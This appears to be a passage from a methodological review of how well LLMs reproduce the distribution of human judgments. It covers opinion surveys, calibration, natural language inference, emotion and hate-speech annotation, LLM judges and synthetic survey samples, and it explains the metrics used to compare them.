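GPT-4's raw token probabilities were worse than using no model, because nearly all the probability fell on one or two answers. A researcher who tried only this method would have concluded that GPT-4 contained almost no information about public opinion.

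Meister and colleagues found a similar result in a simpler test, in which they told models the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated ones, while written sequences and verbalized distributions came much closer. However, in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), an LLM wrote too many ones when asked for a sequence of 100 draws, even though it could usually identify which probability had produced a given set of ones and zeros.

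On the survey questions, the error was larger for written sequences than for verbalized distributions, by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Opus. Meister and colleagues call this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Some of the gap must be sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. They recommend having the model state the distribution and, if a project needs individual simulated answers, using ordinary software to draw them from that distribution.

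Naming a group also led models to stereotype it. Real Democrats answered "very unlikely to read" 33% of the time and "very likely" 12%, while models playing Democrats gave those answers 13% and 25% of the time. Adding examples of real answer distributions to the prompt narrowed the gap considerably, so it is worth including even a little human data from similar questions.

### Newer models

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same three datasets. With persona steering, the verbalized distributions had a mean total variation distance of 0.288. This is no better than the 0.226 to 0.291 of the five older models, although the older averages include the easier few-shot prompts.

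Token probabilities remained too concentrated. On an entropy scale where an even spread is 1, the human distributions averaged 0.75, the token probabilities 0.32 and the verbalized distributions 0.85. On the US polls, GPT-4.1's token probabilities were 0.55 from the human shares, as bad as GPT-4's overall average two years earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were much closer, at 0.34, so the size of the error varies between models.

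Verbalized distributions err in the opposite direction, and they can score well by coincidence. In one test that named no country, OLMo-3.1's verbalized distributions matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly, and so were the model's. In another test, on three models, verbalized distributions matched the shape of the human distribution better than token probabilities did, but the two methods' top answers were about equally close to the human top answer.

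The two methods also disagreed about the top answer on 37% of the questions in that test. Liu and colleagues see this as a fault of verbalized distributions, because a verbalized distribution may favor an answer that the model would not itself give. They propose a weighted average of the two distributions, which raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6% but increased the distance from the human shares from 0.288 to 0.338. That trade-off is reasonable for studying how a simulated respondent will behave, but someone replacing annotators would get a worse estimate of the human shares.

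Ni and colleagues found that verbalized distributions also beat repeated sampling on annotation tasks. Token probabilities can still be useful when a researcher has human data to correct them. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), corrected token probabilities from smaller Llama models gave the closest match to human opinions in 10 of 24 settings. Without such data, the best starting point is to ask the model to verbalize a distribution for a named group of annotators, which takes one call.

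### How researchers learned to ask for confidence

Separate studies test whether an LLM can identify when its answer is right. They mostly use questions with known answers, so their results don't show how well a model predicts votes.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They first found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability it assigned to that answer being true. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt contained 20 worked examples, and again when the prompt showed the model five of its own answers before asking about one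 of them.

They also trained models to predict *P(IK)*, for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. The training labels came from 30 attempts at each question. The predictions worked well on trivia questions like those in the training data but were often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues found that training a model with human feedback, which teaches it to produce responses people prefer, made its token probabilities far too extreme. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this in their tests. But users of commercial chatbots often had no access to token probabilities.

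*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared verbalized confidence with answer frequencies from 10 samples. For GPT-4 on science exam questions, the expected calibration error was 0.219 with sampling and 0.201 with verbalized confidence. It fell to 0.056 when GPT-4 gave four guesses with a probability for each, so most of the gain on that dataset came from considering alternatives. Verbalized confidence helped less consistently with the open model Llama 2.

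Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, organized the options into a prompt, a way to obtain several answers and a rule for combining them. One rule weights each sampled answer by its verbalized confidence. If Yᵢ is the i-th answer and Cᵢ its confidence, the confidence in answer Y is

C(Y) = Σ 1[Yᵢ = Y] Cᵢ / Σ Cᵢ.

Suppose an LLM answers "hateful" twice, with 90% and 80% confidence, and "not hateful" once, with 60%. Weighting each answer by its confidence gives "hateful" a combined confidence of (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6), or 74%, compared with 67% from counting answers. Most of the verbalized scores in the study were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. No technique was consistently the best.

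### Alternatives, distractors and several estimates

Recent methods build on the idea of making the model consider other answers. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, had models reason about every possible answer before writing a probability distribution over them. For open questions, the models assigned the remaining probability to "none of the above". The table shows GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) on three sets of multiple-choice questions, from easiest to hardest.

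| Method | MedQA (medicine) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | MedXpertQA (harder medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.564 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.092 | 0.402 |
| Verbalized distribution | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.290 |

The distribution helped on the harder questions and slightly hurt on the easiest ones, where GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. In tests with a small Qwen model, producing the distribution took about 50% more tokens than producing a single confidence score. An error of 0.290 is still very large, so the numbers need checking before use even when the model reasons over all the answers.

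Writing the whole distribution in one response can also hide inconsistency in the model's judgments, because the model can make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) exposes the inconsistency by asking about each answer separately. In the paper's example, a model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

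Their method, DINCO, has the model generate such alternative answers (*distractors*). If the model's total confidence across all the answers exceeds 1, DINCO divides its confidence in the original answer by that total. Here, 0.6/1.2 gives 50%. A second, smaller language model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. DINCO then averages the result with the share of repeated samples that agree with the original answer.

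On trivia questions, the open model Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.097 using DINCO with five distractors and five samples, compared with 0.236 using ten samples alone. DINCO took 32% more computation than the ten samples, but even 100 samples did not match its ECE. On difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.089 with DINCO, 0.161 with a version of DINCO that needs only text, and 0.220 with sampling.

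In an annotation task, the other categories already serve as distractors. A researcher could ask about each category in a separate call and divide each score by the total, as in the P(True) rows of the invented example. But the total could be high for two reasons. The model may accept any claim about an item it can't judge, or the item may support two readings, so that high scores for both are reasonable. Dividing by the total treats the two cases alike.

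Asking for several estimates of the same probability is less promising. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaged them. For one statement about a birdwatcher, a GPT-6.1 model answered 2% when asked directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.925%.

Jhang specified 45 tests in advance across five model setups, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eleven confirmed a difference, some for better and some for worse, and only one difference was clearly large enough to matter by Jhang's threshold. In that test, the open model gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, and asking for five estimates raised the error by about 10 points. In a follow-up on calculable probabilities, asking for weights raised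 the average error by 2 to 3 points. Averaging with the weights rather than without them changed it by only about 0.05 points, so the added error came from the request for weights. The five estimates cannot replace five annotators, because they come from one response and their spread describes uncertainty about a single number.

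## How close the match is for inference, emotion and hate speech

An LLM will give vote shares for any item, but how closely they match real votes depends on the task, as does how precisely we can measure the match. For inference, ChaosNLI has 100 votes on every pair of sentences, while the usual datasets for emotion and hate speech have only a handful per comment.

### One hundred votes per sentence pair

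ChaosNLI's task is *natural language inference*, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, does "She was so happy she couldn't stop smiling" follow from "She smiled back"? ChaosNLI relabelled about 3,100 such pairs from older datasets, and the new majority label differed from the original on 22% of its items. Some minority votes may be mistakes. *Evade* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) points out that errors are hard to separate from plausible variation when several labels can be valid, so an LLM that fails to predict a vote has not necessarily missed a valid interpretation.

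In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) ran an early test of instruction-following LLMs on this data. They asked the models to answer each item, not to predict how people would vote. They used token probabilities for GPT-3 and Stable Vicuna, and the share of each answer over repeated samples for Flan-T5. The table covers the 1,599 pairs from one of the older datasets and the 100 items across all of ChaosNLI on which people disagreed most.

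| Model | Majority label correct, 1,599 pairs | Total variation distance, 1,599 pairs | Total variation distance, 100 most divisive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 72.6% | 0.293 | 0.362 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 63.3% | 0.402 | 0.494 |
| Stable Vicuna | 45.4% | 0.342 | 0.240 |

GPT-3 put nearly all its probability on one answer for most items, with an entropy below 0.1, whereas human entropy was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. Stable Vicuna was the worst of the three models at picking the majority label but came closest to human judgments on the most divisive items, because it spread its probability across the labels on almost every item. Lee and colleagues dismiss this match as a coincidence, and they are surely right, but the same coincidence can occur in any test that uses only contested items.

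Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tested whether a few human explanations could replace labels from a large crowd. Four linguists had labeled some of the ChaosNLI pairs and written their reasons. Chen and colleagues put these reasons into prompts for two open models, Mixtral and Llama 3 70B, and read the token probabilities of the three answers. They averaged the probabilities over all six orders of the answer options, because LLMs tend to favor certain positions, and softened them with a temperature of 20.

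| Prediction for 341 pairs | Total variation distance from the 100 votes |
|---|---|
| Single label from the original dataset | 0.435 |
| Equal probability for every label | 0.350 |
| Mixtral, no human input | 0.342 |
| The four linguists' own votes | 0.296 |
| Mixtral with explanations | 0.290 |
| Llama 3, no human input | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 with explanations | 0.258 |
| Llama 3 with explanations and labels | 0.245 |
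| Mixtral with explanations and labels | 0.232 |

Without explanations or labels in its prompt, Llama 3 matched the crowd more closely than the four linguists did. Part of its advantage is that four votes give very coarse shares, while a softened probability can take any value. Adding explanations alone did little to improve Llama 3's match. Both models improved more when the prompt also included the linguists' labels, which showed them the four votes.

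Soft labels closer to the human shares did not always make better training data. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on several sets of soft labels. One version of Mixtral's probabilities was 0.239 from the human shares, while the few votes in the original dataset were 0.295 away. Yet the classifier trained on Mixtral's probabilities had an F1, a labeling score from 0 to 1, of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the original votes. Chen and colleagues suspect that item-by-item distances miss how soft labels vary across the dataset, and they recommend also reporting a correlation.

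Both papers also report the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, the square root of the divergence, as "JSD". A divergence of 0.09 is a distance of 0.3, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge how closely an LLM matches human judgments.

### Pooling models into a crowd

A single LLM tends to repeat itself, which makes a mixed panel of models attractive. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on natural language inference in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*. They gave the models exactly the same instructions as the human annotators and treated each response as one participant. They built artificial crowds in three ways: by varying the generation settings, by using models of different sizes from one family, and by pooling distinct LLMs.

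Kulmizev and colleagues found that ensembles of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but the models also made idiosyncratic judgments and disagreed in different patterns than people did. The models' explanations were longer than human ones but much less varied in style. The researchers conclude that LLMs may be useful for generating diverse annotations but cannot simply replace human annotators.

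A pool of LLMs can match people's overall distribution of labels and still differ from them on which items are contested. For example, people might split 90/10 on one pair of sentences and 60/40 on another, while the pool splits 60/40 on the first and 90/10 on the second. Both groups have an average split of 75/25 and the same average amount of disagreement, but anyone who used the pool to find contested items would pick the wrong pair. A researcher who wants to replace a crowd with a pool therefore has to compare them item by item.

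### Emotions: 28 categories and very few votes

GoEmotions is a dataset of 58,011 Reddit comments that annotators labeled using 27 emotion categories and "neutral". Most comments have three to five annotators. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* compares the annotators' votes on 2,000 comments with the answers of four LLMs, which had no examples or extra training for the task. It also includes RoBERTa, a small language model already fine-tuned (trained further) on GoEmotions.

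| Model | Mean JSD from the human shares | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |

The LLMs were about 1.5 to 2 times as far from the human shares as RoBERTa was, and their uncertainty only weakly tracked people's. Correcting the LLMs' outputs with human labels reduced the JSD by at most 14%, and every LLM remained well behind RoBERTa.

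Some of this gap may be noise from having few votes per comment. Suppose readers would divide evenly among four emotions on a comment. A model that outputs the exact population shares would still get an average JSD of 0.27 if only three readers vote, and 0.16 if five do. On comments like that, this perfect model would score barely better than RoBERTa. Having few votes also limits how high the entropy correlations can go. Kohli found that this measure needs far more votes per item, even with only three categories.

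But noise affects RoBERTa and the LLMs alike, and it can't explain the results on comments where all annotators agreed. On those comments, a model that matched the annotators would have a JSD of zero. RoBERTa's JSD was 0.10, while the LLMs' ranged from 0.31 to 0.56.

The format of the task may explain more of the gap than the noise does. The prompt told the LLMs to select *all* emotions that apply, and most of them selected many. Added up over the 28 categories, GPT-5.4-mini's selection rates exceeded the human shares by 57 percentage points and Llama's by about 100. These differences would add up to zero if the models' totals matched the human total. Qwen3-8B exceeded the human total by only 12 points, and it also had the lowest JSD. If a model always selects the emotion that every annotator chose, plus one more, and the two share the probability equally, the JSD is 0.31 even though the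 model never misses the right answer. A prompt that asked for the share of annotators choosing each emotion might well produce a smaller gap.

The comparison may also overstate how closely RoBERTa matches human labels. The study drew its 2,000 comments from GoEmotions and does not report whether RoBERTa was trained on some of them. The usual training set contains 43,410 comments, about three quarters of the dataset, so the overlap could be large. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained only a final layer on top of an unchanged RoBERTa and tested it on separate comments. Their JSD was between 0.49 and 0.54, no better than Qwen3-8B's. The two studies used different samples, but training on human labels evidently doesn't guarantee a JSD as low as 0.30.

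The errors of the four LLMs differ greatly between emotions:

| Emotion | Correlation between LLM and human rates | LLM rate minus human rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63 to 0.76 | −2 to 0 |
| Love | 0.51 to 0.66 | −2 to +1 |
| Annoyance | 0.27 to 0.32 | +1 to +11 |
| Disapproval | 0.23 to 0.31 | +2 to +27 |
| Neutral | 0.18 to 0.36 | −14 to +16 |
| Approval | 0.10 to 0.15 | −2 to +9 |

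People usually express gratitude with an obvious word such as "thanks", whereas a reader has to infer approval from the situation. The study scored how closely each emotion is tied to particular words, and this score correlated 0.51 with how well LLMs matched people on that emotion. It recommends validating LLM labels with humans for any emotion where the correlation between LLMs and people is below 0.3. By that standard, all four models need human checks on approval.

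A second dataset, EmoBank, contains people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how pleasant, arousing and dominant a text feels. The LLMs' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for pleasantness, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. Qwen3-8B again had the smallest average error, but also the weakest correlations. It avoided large errors by keeping its ratings near the middle of the scale, much as Stable Vicuna did on the divisive sentence pairs.

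### Forecasting the split on hate speech

Ni and colleagues asked LLMs directly what share of annotators would choose a label. One of their datasets contains posts from the social network Gab that people had labeled as hate speech or not. Another records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The other three use GoEmotions comments, with the emotions merged so that the labels record whether a comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion.

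For each dataset, Ni and colleagues took 1,000 items at random and 200 contested ones, where at least two annotators dissented and the minority cast between a third and half of the votes. Every item had at least four votes. The researchers gave the LLMs the original annotation guidelines and told them to consider why people might disagree. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

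In 120 matched comparisons, Ni and colleagues compared the answer shares a model stated with the frequency of each answer in ten samples. The stated shares were closer to the human votes in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested ones, and had the better variance correlation in 95%. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

The prompts account for part of that win. When sampling, Ni and colleagues asked for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split among annotators would therefore give the majority label every time, and the samples would show no disagreement. The experiment strongly supports asking for the share, but it doesn't test the kind of sampling used in the emotion study, where each model gave its own judgment.

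Adding examples to the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Ni and colleagues added five items with their real vote shares, four on which people agreed and one on which they did not. This improved both the distance and the variance correlation in 80% of comparisons on random hate speech posts, but it made the distance worse in every comparison on chatbot preferences. Meister and colleagues had found that examples helped considerably with opinion surveys. Because the effect varies by task, researchers should test prompts with and without examples on items that have human votes before choosing one.

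Larger models did better overall, but the gains were bigger for the majority label than for the split. Across 30 combinations of dataset, prompt and reasoning method, majority-label prediction improved with size in 87%, the distance on random items in 70%, and the distance on contested items in only 57%. For negative emotions, the variance correlation got worse with size in all six setups. Switching to a bigger model is therefore an unreliable way to improve vote forecasts.

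### Do reasoning models miss disagreement?

The best-known claim from this study is that reasoning models do worse on items that divide people. A *reasoning model* is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to write long reasoning before it answers. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series with ordinary chat models, which either answered immediately or were told to reason step by step first. Across contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the votes than the chat models did in only 18% of settings.

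The table shows the average total variation distance across model sizes, for prompts without examples. The last column shows DeBERTa, a small language model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares.

| Items | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model | DeBERTa, trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, random | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 | 0.115 |
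| Chatbot preference, random | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.272 |
| Positive emotion, random | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.178 |
| Negative emotion, random | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.168 |
| Ambiguous emotion, random | 0.273 | 0.252 | 0.257 | 0.186 |
| Hate speech, contested | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| Chatbot preference, contested | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.109 |
| Positive emotion, contested | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.166 |
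| Negative emotion, contested | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| Ambiguous emotion, contested | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.153 |

On contested items, the reasoning models were further from the human votes than chat models prompted to reason step by step on all five datasets. They were closer than the chat models' immediate answers on four of the five, but with examples in the prompt, they were further away than immediate answers on four of the five. On random items, the reasoning models were closer to the votes than the step-by-step chat models on every dataset except ambiguous emotions. So the claim holds on contested items when the comparison is with a chat model that reasons step by step, but it is too broad for reasoning models in general.

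The contested test also has a serious flaw, because a model can improve its score by answering closer to 50%, whether or not it can identify which items are contested. The minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a program that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 0.167. Every average LLM error in the contested rows is larger than that.

Choosing items by their observed votes makes this problem worse. If 20% of all potential annotators would dissent on a comment, about a fifth of five-person panels will have exactly two dissenters. The comment then enters the contested set with a 60/40 split, and a model that correctly forecasts 80/20 gets a penalty of 0.2. Some of the reasoning models' apparent overconfidence could come from such items. A fairer test would select items with one set of votes and score the models against another.

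Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer leads a model to look for one interpretation. They examined 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model of the same size. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply in the same way, while V3's took account of people with different backgrounds. Extending the reasoning models' output by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait" rarely produced a significant improvement.

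That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate it because only the largest model, R1 itself, went through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The smaller ones learned by imitating R1's output. R1 dates from January 2025, and the newer LLMs in the emotion study were small, so neither study is good evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Anyone who wants to use one of those should test it by asking for vote shares on a few hundred items with known votes, including uncontroversial ones.

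### Small models trained on votes

On random items, DeBERTa came closer to human votes than the average LLM on four of the five datasets, often by a wide margin, and it also beat the best LLM setup on those four. On hate speech, its distance from human votes was 0.115, against 0.135 for the best LLM, and its variance correlation was 0.55, against 0.46. But it needed 2,000 training posts with at least four votes each. Collecting those votes is a large annotation project, and most projects that use LLMs do so because they don't have such data.

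Chatbot preferences were the exception. DeBERTa's variance correlation was 0.02 after training on 1,250 items, so it had learned almost nothing about which pairs of answers divide people. The best LLM reached 0.23 without any training on the votes. But on the contested preferences, DeBERTa had a distance of 0.109, far better than any LLM, most likely because it predicted close to 50% on nearly everything.

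### Predicting each annotator separately

Vote shares don't include who chose which label. If a dataset identifies its annotators, a model can predict each person's label and then count the predicted votes, instead of predicting vote shares directly. The 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a recurring competition for models of annotator disagreement, tested both approaches (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item in one task and the label that a particular annotator would give in the other.

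The four datasets covered irony in nine languages, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. For the two datasets with rating scales, the organizers used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If the annotator chose 6, predicting 5 is therefore a smaller mistake than predicting 1, whereas total variation distance would treat both mistakes the same.

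Several teams started by predicting how individual annotators would label each item. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed an LLM ten earlier labels from an annotator and asked how that person would label a new item. They report that the LLM predicted individual labels effectively and that combining its predictions gave competitive soft labels. Another team, Opt-ICL, trained an LLM on more than 40 datasets rich in human disagreement, then on each competition dataset. The team also filled the prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit.

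A third team, BoN Appetit, found that averaging or voting over several LLM responses reliably improved its predictions. Generating many responses and selecting the best one works well in mathematics but did not help here, possibly because mathematics problems have a correct answer to select for.

LLMs did not win every task. The team that placed first in predicting the distribution of irony labels used XLM-R, a small multilingual language model, with artificially varied training examples. The irony dataset has about five votes per item, but its more than 18,000 items give a small model plenty to learn from.

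The annotator-by-annotator approach can extend a panel's votes to items the panel never read. It only works for people whose earlier labels are available, so it can't supply the votes of a new group.

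## How close the match is for quality ratings, preferences and surveys

Annotators who label hate speech may disagree, but they share a codebook and describe the same comment. People who rate a summary from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two chatbot answers, rely more on their own standards. Survey respondents describe only themselves, so nobody can correct a woman who says she distrusts banks. An LLM therefore has to match the spread of answers across a population, which it can't do by giving the same sensible answer every time.

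LLM estimates of attitudes are also hard to check. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. An election forecast requires no interviews and can later be checked against the vote count. The share of voters who would choose a candidate today is less clearly defined, and usually only another survey can test an LLM's estimate of it.

### Judges that agree with one another

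*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares people with 42 LLM judges, models that grade other systems' answers. The answers were in eight Indian languages and covered health, finance and everyday life. The main comparison uses only five of the judges, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, on 1,182 answers that three people had rated independently. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

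| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the LLM judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreed much less with people. Agreement among the judges alone would not have revealed this gap. Most of the gap closed on task quality, in all three subject areas. However, task quality is the only criterion the study treats as verifiable, and people can often also check whether a fact is invented, so subjectivity may not be what separates the criteria.

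The gap was larger for preferences. When LLM judges chose the better of two health answers, their agreement was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dataset combines its annotators' judgments into a single reference, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement among people.

### Why averaging changes the comparison

Many studies compare a judge with the average of several human ratings, then compare the result with the agreement between two individual people. This flatters the judge, because an average contains less noise than one person's rating. If k equally variable ratings correlate ρ with one another and r with some other score, their average correlates with that score at

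r √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

For task quality, the judge agrees with human ratings less closely than another person does. Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one person and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. The held-out person scores 0.55 and the judge 0.49. This *matched reference* avoids a misleading comparison. Averaging all three people's ratings raises the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which would make the judges appear to beat humans because the correlation between two people is only 0.474.

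The same formula applies to panels of judges. Mukherjee and colleagues report their results as angles, whose cosines are correlations. Converted to correlations with the two-person reference, they are:

| Criterion | One judge | Average of two judges | Average of five judges | One held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
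| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Averaging helps, and two judges are enough to beat one person on task quality. But averaging doesn't remove the errors the judges share, so the correlation levels off at r/√ρ as more judges are added. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match one person on the two subjective criteria.

That is slightly overstated, because they assume that the gain shrinks by a constant factor with each added judge, while under the formula it shrinks more slowly. The formula gives limits of about 0.42 for linguistic acceptability and 0.49 for hallucinations, and the second is above the level of one person. But by the same formula, the average of five people would reach about 0.62 on both criteria, which is higher than any number of these judges could reach.

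Training the judges on human ratings did little to make them agree with people. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human ratings of health answers. The spread of the models' scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but their correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

### Are the same items hard for people and for judges?

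Even a judge whose average scores are good may struggle with different items than people do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Seventeen open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries. For each panel, the researchers fitted a model from educational testing, in which the odds of a rating of c + 1 rather than c depend on four quantities:

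log(P(c + 1)/P(c)) = summary quality − rater strictness − criterion strictness − threshold for that step.

The fitted model gives an expected rating for every rater, summary and criterion. Cong and colleagues call the average absolute difference between actual and expected ratings *residual hardness*. It is high when ratings differ from expected ratings for reasons other than a strict rater or a bad summary.

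The human and model panels' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.15. When the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for hardness. The mismatch in hardness also depended on the criterion. Counting as "hard" anything above a panel's own median, consistency was hard for the models on 75% of summaries and for people on 51%, while coherence was hard for the models on 35% and for people on 57%.

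Some of this mismatch must be noise, because eight ratings give only a rough estimate of how hard an item is. Still, the result is a reason not to use disagreement among small LLM judges to decide which items need human review. Cong and colleagues found that features such as the length and vocabulary of the article and summary partly predict which items are easy for people but hard for models.

### Silicon samples and their critics

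Replacing survey respondents with LLMs became popular after Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a model the demographic backgrounds of real people and had it answer as those people might. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the model's answers reproduced the distribution of opinions in many subgroups. The researchers called the simulated respondents *silicon samples* and the match *algorithmic fidelity*, but did not test whether each simulated person answered like the real one.

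Bisbee and colleagues (2024) objected that simulated answers vary too little and that estimates based on them are unstable. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites this work as evidence that LLMs can misrepresent variation both in the whole population and within subgroups.

Instability now seems a weaker objection. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), reports that the synthetic samples could be consistent over time without matching people equally well. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for security surveys. Repeated runs gave nearly identical distributions that still differed from the human one, and because this error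 was systematic, more runs would not have helped.

The lack of variation has been more persistent. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 100 opinion questions while playing various personas. It gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the persona-question pairs. Asking it directly for the distribution of answers cut the distance from the human results by more than half, to 0.22. Meister and colleagues found about the same distance for GPT-4.

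### Equal averages, different populations

If an LLM simulates people's ratings of a proposed tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), its average rating can match theirs even when its answers don't.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 1.61 |
| LLM | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.63 |

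The means are identical, but the total variation distance is 0.60. The simulated answers show near indifference to the tax, which deeply divides the real population. Predicting 20% for every answer, without a model, would give a distance of only 0.20.

The LLM's narrow spread also exaggerates effect sizes in experiments. Suppose an advertisement raises the mean by 0.3 points for both people and the LLM, and leaves the spreads unchanged. Researchers often report *Cohen's d*, the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation. It would be 0.19 for people and 0.47 for the LLM. The sample size an experiment needs is roughly proportional to 1/d². A researcher who used the simulation to plan the experiment would need about 6.5 times as many people as they recruited, even though the LLM predicted the means with and without the advertisement perfectly.

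*Beyond Averages* (2026) compares LLM responses with unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on how Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 promotional conditions. The LLMs reproduced the preferences under each condition reasonably well, but missed how much the quantities bought varied between buyers, including the extremes.

### Scores on recent benchmarks

The broadest benchmark of simulated respondents is SimBench, which combines 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and judgments, including ChaosNLI. In Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, 45 models predicted how a group's answers would divide. With P for the human distribution, Q for the model's and U for an even spread over all answers, the score is

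S = 100 (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where TVD is total variation distance. In practice, the denominator is an average over the dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. The LLM in the tax example would score −200.

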